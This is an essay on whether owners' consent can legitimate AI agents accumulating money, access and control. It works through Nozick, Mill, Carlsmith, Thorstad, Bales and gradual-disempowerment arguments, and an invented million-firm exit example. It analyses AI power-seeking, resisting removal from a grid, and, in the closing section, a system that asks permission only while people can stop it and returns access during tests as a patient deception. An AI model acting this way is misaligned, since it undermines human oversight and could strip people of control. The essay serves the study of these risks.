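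Still, Nozick's water-hole example shows that even on his theory, an unbroken chain of voluntary purchases doesn't always justify the resulting ownership. He also left open whether rights must give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror".

### Freedom that nobody can give away

Mill (1859) argues in *On Liberty* that the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. We usually let people make their own bargains because we value their freedom. A man who sells himself uses that freedom once and then has none left, which defeats the reason for letting him decide.

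Nozick disagreed with Mill and thought a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery. A more moderate reply to Mill is that people often give up some future freedom, as when they take out thirty-year mortgages, join armies or have children. If that made their consent invalid, hardly anyone could validly make a serious commitment.

Mill can accept this because his argument is against giving up one's freedom completely and permanently. Short of that, he was reluctant to interfere. If someone steps onto a bridge known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks we may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, we should warn him and let him choose. By the same reasoning, an owner who wants to give an AI agent risky access should get a clear warning, and her decision should then stand. A grant she could never take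 back would be much closer to the slave contract. So under Mill's argument, the million firms may connect as long as they can really disconnect later.

Other philosophers hold that some powers can't be transferred because of what they are. Locke thought that nobody has unlimited power over his own life, so nobody can give such power to a master. He also thought that legislatures can't hand over their lawmaking power, because the people gave them the power to make laws, not to choose other lawmakers. We still treat some public roles this way. A voter can't sell her vote, and a juror can't send a substitute, even if both sides are willing.

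The view that some powers of office are untransferable needs a limit, or nobody in office could get any help. A judge may use a clerk, and a mayor may let an AI system draft the budget. The best version of the view allows such help but leaves the final say with the official. The mayor can use the draft as long as she can reject it and voters can remove her from office. Her right to reject it means much less if the city can no longer write a budget without the AI system. The view also covers only a few special powers, so it offers little guidance on money, data or computing time, which anyone may give away.

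These arguments all concern duties that an individual owner can't cancel. An owner can give up only his own claims. *Nozick’s Libertarian Theory of Justice* also mentions the possibility that some duties hold even when everybody consents, and he would be unable to release anyone from those either. His consent means that the provider doesn't wrong him, but it doesn't determine how much the provider may collect from everybody else.

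### How much power is worrying?

AI systems need some resources to do useful work, so the question is when those resources become dangerous. Carlsmith's definition of power in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is too broad to answer this, because it covers anything that helps with many different objectives. Even a $20 subscription counts as a little power. He worries about misaligned power-seeking, which he defines as active efforts by an AI system to gain or keep power in ways its designers didn't intend, because of a problem with its objectives. In his example, an AI system that runs an electrical grid wrongly cuts off one of two towns during storms. That could do a lot of harm, but the system isn't seeking power unless it also does something like hacking into more computers or resisting attempts to remove it from the grid.

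Carlsmith's definition of misaligned power-seeking depends on what the designers intended, not on what the owner of the resources agreed to. An AI agent might ask for a server it doesn't need for its task, and even if the owner validly agreed, that could still be misaligned power-seeking. The definition also wouldn't apply to AI agents that a company designed to collect as many permissions as possible, however much they collected, because they would be doing what their designers wanted.

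Carlsmith is concerned about AI systems taking power from people who have lost control of them, but he doesn't assume that humans should always keep power. A transfer that people chose and can still reverse falls outside his concern. If they can no longer reverse it, the transfer is harder to classify, because it began with their agreement but continues whatever they now want.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) separates three claims in the argument that AI systems will seek power with catastrophic results. The first is that certain things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent systems would therefore pursue them. The third is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. The argument needs the third claim, but Thorstad thinks its defenders mostly support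 only the first two. To illustrate the difference, he says he would like to be paid every month but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the law.

Thorstad makes a similar objection to a 2015 mathematical model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which a superintelligent system divides its resources among regions of the universe to maximise the total value it gets from them. The system prefers to drain a region it is indifferent to if the resources would be worth more to it elsewhere. The model shows what a system would do if it were indifferent to the region humans occupy, but Thorstad replies that somebody still has to argue that AI systems will be indifferent to it.

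Thorstad's criticism is fair, and it counts against treating every request for a bigger budget as the start of a takeover. But his example is less reassuring about resources that people give willingly. The scruples that keep him from robbing a bank wouldn't stop him from accepting repeated pay rises. An AI system could respect property and the law as much as he does and still acquire a great deal if people kept giving it more.

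### Which kinds of disempowerment matter?

An AI system can gain power without anyone else losing it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales explains this by distinguishing power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, which adds to her power-to, while her patients gain years of healthy life. Bales argues that power-seeking arguments are mostly about power-to, so without a further step they don't show that humans will end up with less power.

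He describes three forms that human disempowerment might take:

- domination: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people;
- incapacitation: people lose the ability to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food, shelter or company;
- disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation.

Consent can help make power over others legitimate. In an example Bales takes from the philosopher Amy Allen, a basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where. He doesn't disempower them, because they have agreed to this and it is for their benefit. An AI agent that plans an office's week with everyone's agreement could be in the same position. But one office's agreement can't make up for another person's lost livelihood, and no individual has the authority to sign away humanity's influence over its own future.

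Bales leaves open whether some disempowerment might be good. A cruel dictator losing control of a society would be very different from a democracy losing it. He also considers a future in which AI systems have moral status and greatly outnumber humans. It might then be just for them to have most of the say, though he adds that this wouldn't make it desirable to create such systems.

He is cautious about the most extreme outcomes because they mostly depend on AI systems with goals that no amount of resources could satisfy, and he finds the existing arguments for expecting such systems speculative. A stock-trading system asked for advice on one trade, for example, has no use for vast resources. In a footnote, he allows that many systems with modest needs could together deprive people of what they need, but he sets that possibility aside because it is hard to model.

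### Losing influence one sensible choice at a time

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence permanently even if no AI system plots to take it. People influence the economy and the state partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible but more important influence because economies and states have always needed them. About 60 percent of American GDP has paid for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Businesses serve people because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work.

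If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply than people, each firm has a good reason to use them, and a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose out to competitors that don't. As wages shrink, people have less power as customers. A state that gets its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less need to keep its citizens content. Companies that profit from the change can also use their money to influence politics and public opinion, which makes the change harder to stop. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild version, in which people stay comfortable but have less and less influence, from a severe one, in which they struggle to afford land, energy or food.

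On Nozick's view of voluntary choice, the firms in this story consented even if they adopted AI agents only because their rivals did. He imagines 26 men and 26 women, ranked by how attractive the other sex finds them. They marry in order of rank, until the last man can choose only between marrying the last woman and staying single. Nozick says this man's choice is still voluntary because everyone who narrowed his options acted within their rights. This view is plausible, but it supports the argument of Kulveit and colleagues more than Nozick's, because it shows that a whole economy could reach a state hardly anyone wanted without a single invalid permission.

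It is uncertain how likely this is. Kulveit and colleagues describe mechanisms but don't measure how strong they are. Their argument depends on AI being able to compete with people across nearly all thinking work, whereas past technologies replaced particular tasks and left people others to move into. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a decade, people would have more time to notice what was happening. But the argument doesn't require AI systems to have bad goals, so making each system do what its owner asked wouldn't be enough to prevent this outcome.

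### A million grants that are hard to take back

The figures in this example are invented. A million firms each let one provider's AI agents pay up to $2,000 a month in bills without asking, for a total of up to $2 billion a month. Any firm can disconnect with one click, but a technician then needs 40 hours to move its books into a system that its staff can run. Only 25,000 technicians are available, each working 40 hours a week, so 25,000 firms can leave per week. A firm can go about four weeks without working books before it misses a payroll or tax deadline.

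If *N* firms are connected, *K* firms can leave per week and each can survive *G* weeks without its books, then all of them can leave together safely only if

*N* ≤ *K* × *G*

Here *K* × *G* is 25,000 × 4, or 100,000 firms.

| Firms connected | Monthly spending the AI agents control | Time for all to leave | Share that can leave within four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $100 million | 2 weeks | 100% |
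| 100,000 | $200 million | 4 weeks | 100% |
| 500,000 | $1 billion | 20 weeks | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | $2 billion | 40 weeks | 10% |

When the millionth firm connects, its owner can truthfully say she can leave whenever she likes. In an ordinary week a few hundred firms leave, and each finds a technician at once. But if the provider raises its prices tenfold or its AI agents start misbehaving, and all the firms want to leave in the same month, there are only enough technicians for 100,000 of them. Each firm can still withdraw its permission if it acts alone, but the firms lost the ability to withdraw together once more than about 100,000 had connected, and no one asked them to consent to that.

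A rival's AI agent might be able to move the books in minutes, which would make it much easier to leave this provider. Competition is therefore a protection, but it doesn't help if the problem affects every provider's AI agents, or if people want to rely less on AI systems altogether.

The firms' incentives make this worse. Suppose the AI agent saves each of the million firms $1,000 a month, but each firm that connects adds a fifth of a cent to every firm's monthly costs from their shared dependence, such as higher prices and the risk of everything failing at once. An owner who connects gains $1,000 and loses a fifth of a cent. Once all million have connected, the shared dependence costs each firm $2,000 a month, so each is $1,000 worse off than if nobody had connected. An owner who then disconnects while the others stay connected gives up $1,000 to save a fifth of a cent.

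Better disclosure therefore doesn't fully answer Cohen. An owner could understand all these figures and still be right that connecting is best for her firm. But the result depends on the numbers. If each connection added only a twentieth of a cent, the shared cost would be $500 and every firm would come out ahead. Cohen's objection doesn't show that every large accumulation is bad, only that we can't use the owners' individual permissions to judge whether this one is.

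### Limits, votes and exits

A regulator could limit how much control one provider may accumulate. In the example, a cap of 100,000 firms would let all of a provider's customers leave within a month if it behaved badly. The regulator wouldn't need to guess anyone's motives, and the customers wouldn't need to foresee anything. But ten providers with 100,000 customers each would recreate the original problem if their AI agents failed together, which is quite possible if they all run on the same AI model. A cap also stops willing people from making a deal, so it is open to a complaint similar to Nozick's, that a socialist state would have to forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults". Cohen suggested a gentler tool, a democratically approved tax that keeps differences in wealth within acceptable limits while leaving people free to trade. A charge on each connection would work similarly.

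Collective decisions address the problem that no firm wants to act alone. The owners could vote to limit their dependence on AI agents, and the result would bind everyone. But if 600,000 owners vote to connect and 400,000 vote against, the AI agents still don't have the minority's consent to enter their accounts. A collective decision should therefore be required in addition to individual consent. It can block an accumulation of power that individuals have permitted, but it can't replace an individual's permission for her own mailbox. Voters can make mistakes, and they decide for people who aren't born yet, so they should have to review any large transfer after a few years. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that economic power shapes politics, the first vote also needs to come early, before the AI companies have too much influence over it.

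The third safeguard is to keep withdrawal practical even if everyone leaves at once, which takes more than giving each person a way to disconnect. In the example, this could mean training 250,000 technicians, but requiring providers to keep the books in a form that other systems can use would be much cheaper. If that cut the handover from 40 hours to 4, the same 25,000 technicians could move a quarter of a million firms a week. All million could leave within the month, although they couldn't take back information that had already been copied. A regulator could check this with regular drills in which a random sample of firms runs without AI agents for a week. Drills cost money, and firms under competitive pressure will be tempted to skip them, so the drills probably have to be compulsory.

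The ability to leave together seems the most important of these safeguards, because it lets people correct their mistakes about the others. A cap set too high, or a vote that went the wrong way, does much less damage if everyone can still disconnect. Mill's objection also has little force against a grant that people can really take back, and Nozick's followers should find a rule about exits easier to accept than a limit on what people may do with their property. Where people can't leave quickly enough, as may be true of a power grid or a hospital, it is better to limit how much AI systems control, and that limit should be set by public decision.

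### AI systems that ask first

An AI system that seeks resources only by permission can still acquire a dangerous amount, because having to ask doesn't limit the total. As the example shows, this can happen even if every permission is validly given, and in practice many won't be. Asking does leave people free to refuse, and a system that collects permissions one at a time usually gives them longer to notice than one that hacks a thousand servers overnight.

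It also matters why the system asks. Carlsmith notes that few people would spend their lives trying to build a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A system that seeks more resources will tend to get them in the easiest way, and asking is easy when people approve most requests. The fact that it asks is then weak evidence that its goals are harmless.

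Bales points out that an AI system may prefer peaceful trade to force because people could fight back, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. A system that asks for consent only for this reason needs to ask only while people can stop it, and each server, account or job they hand over can slightly reduce their ability to do so. Other systems might ask because they accept that the decision belongs to the owner. Both kinds would behave alike while people are strong enough to refuse. People could test a system by asking for some of the access back while it is still easy to take, but a system of the first kind that was willing to wait would return it too.
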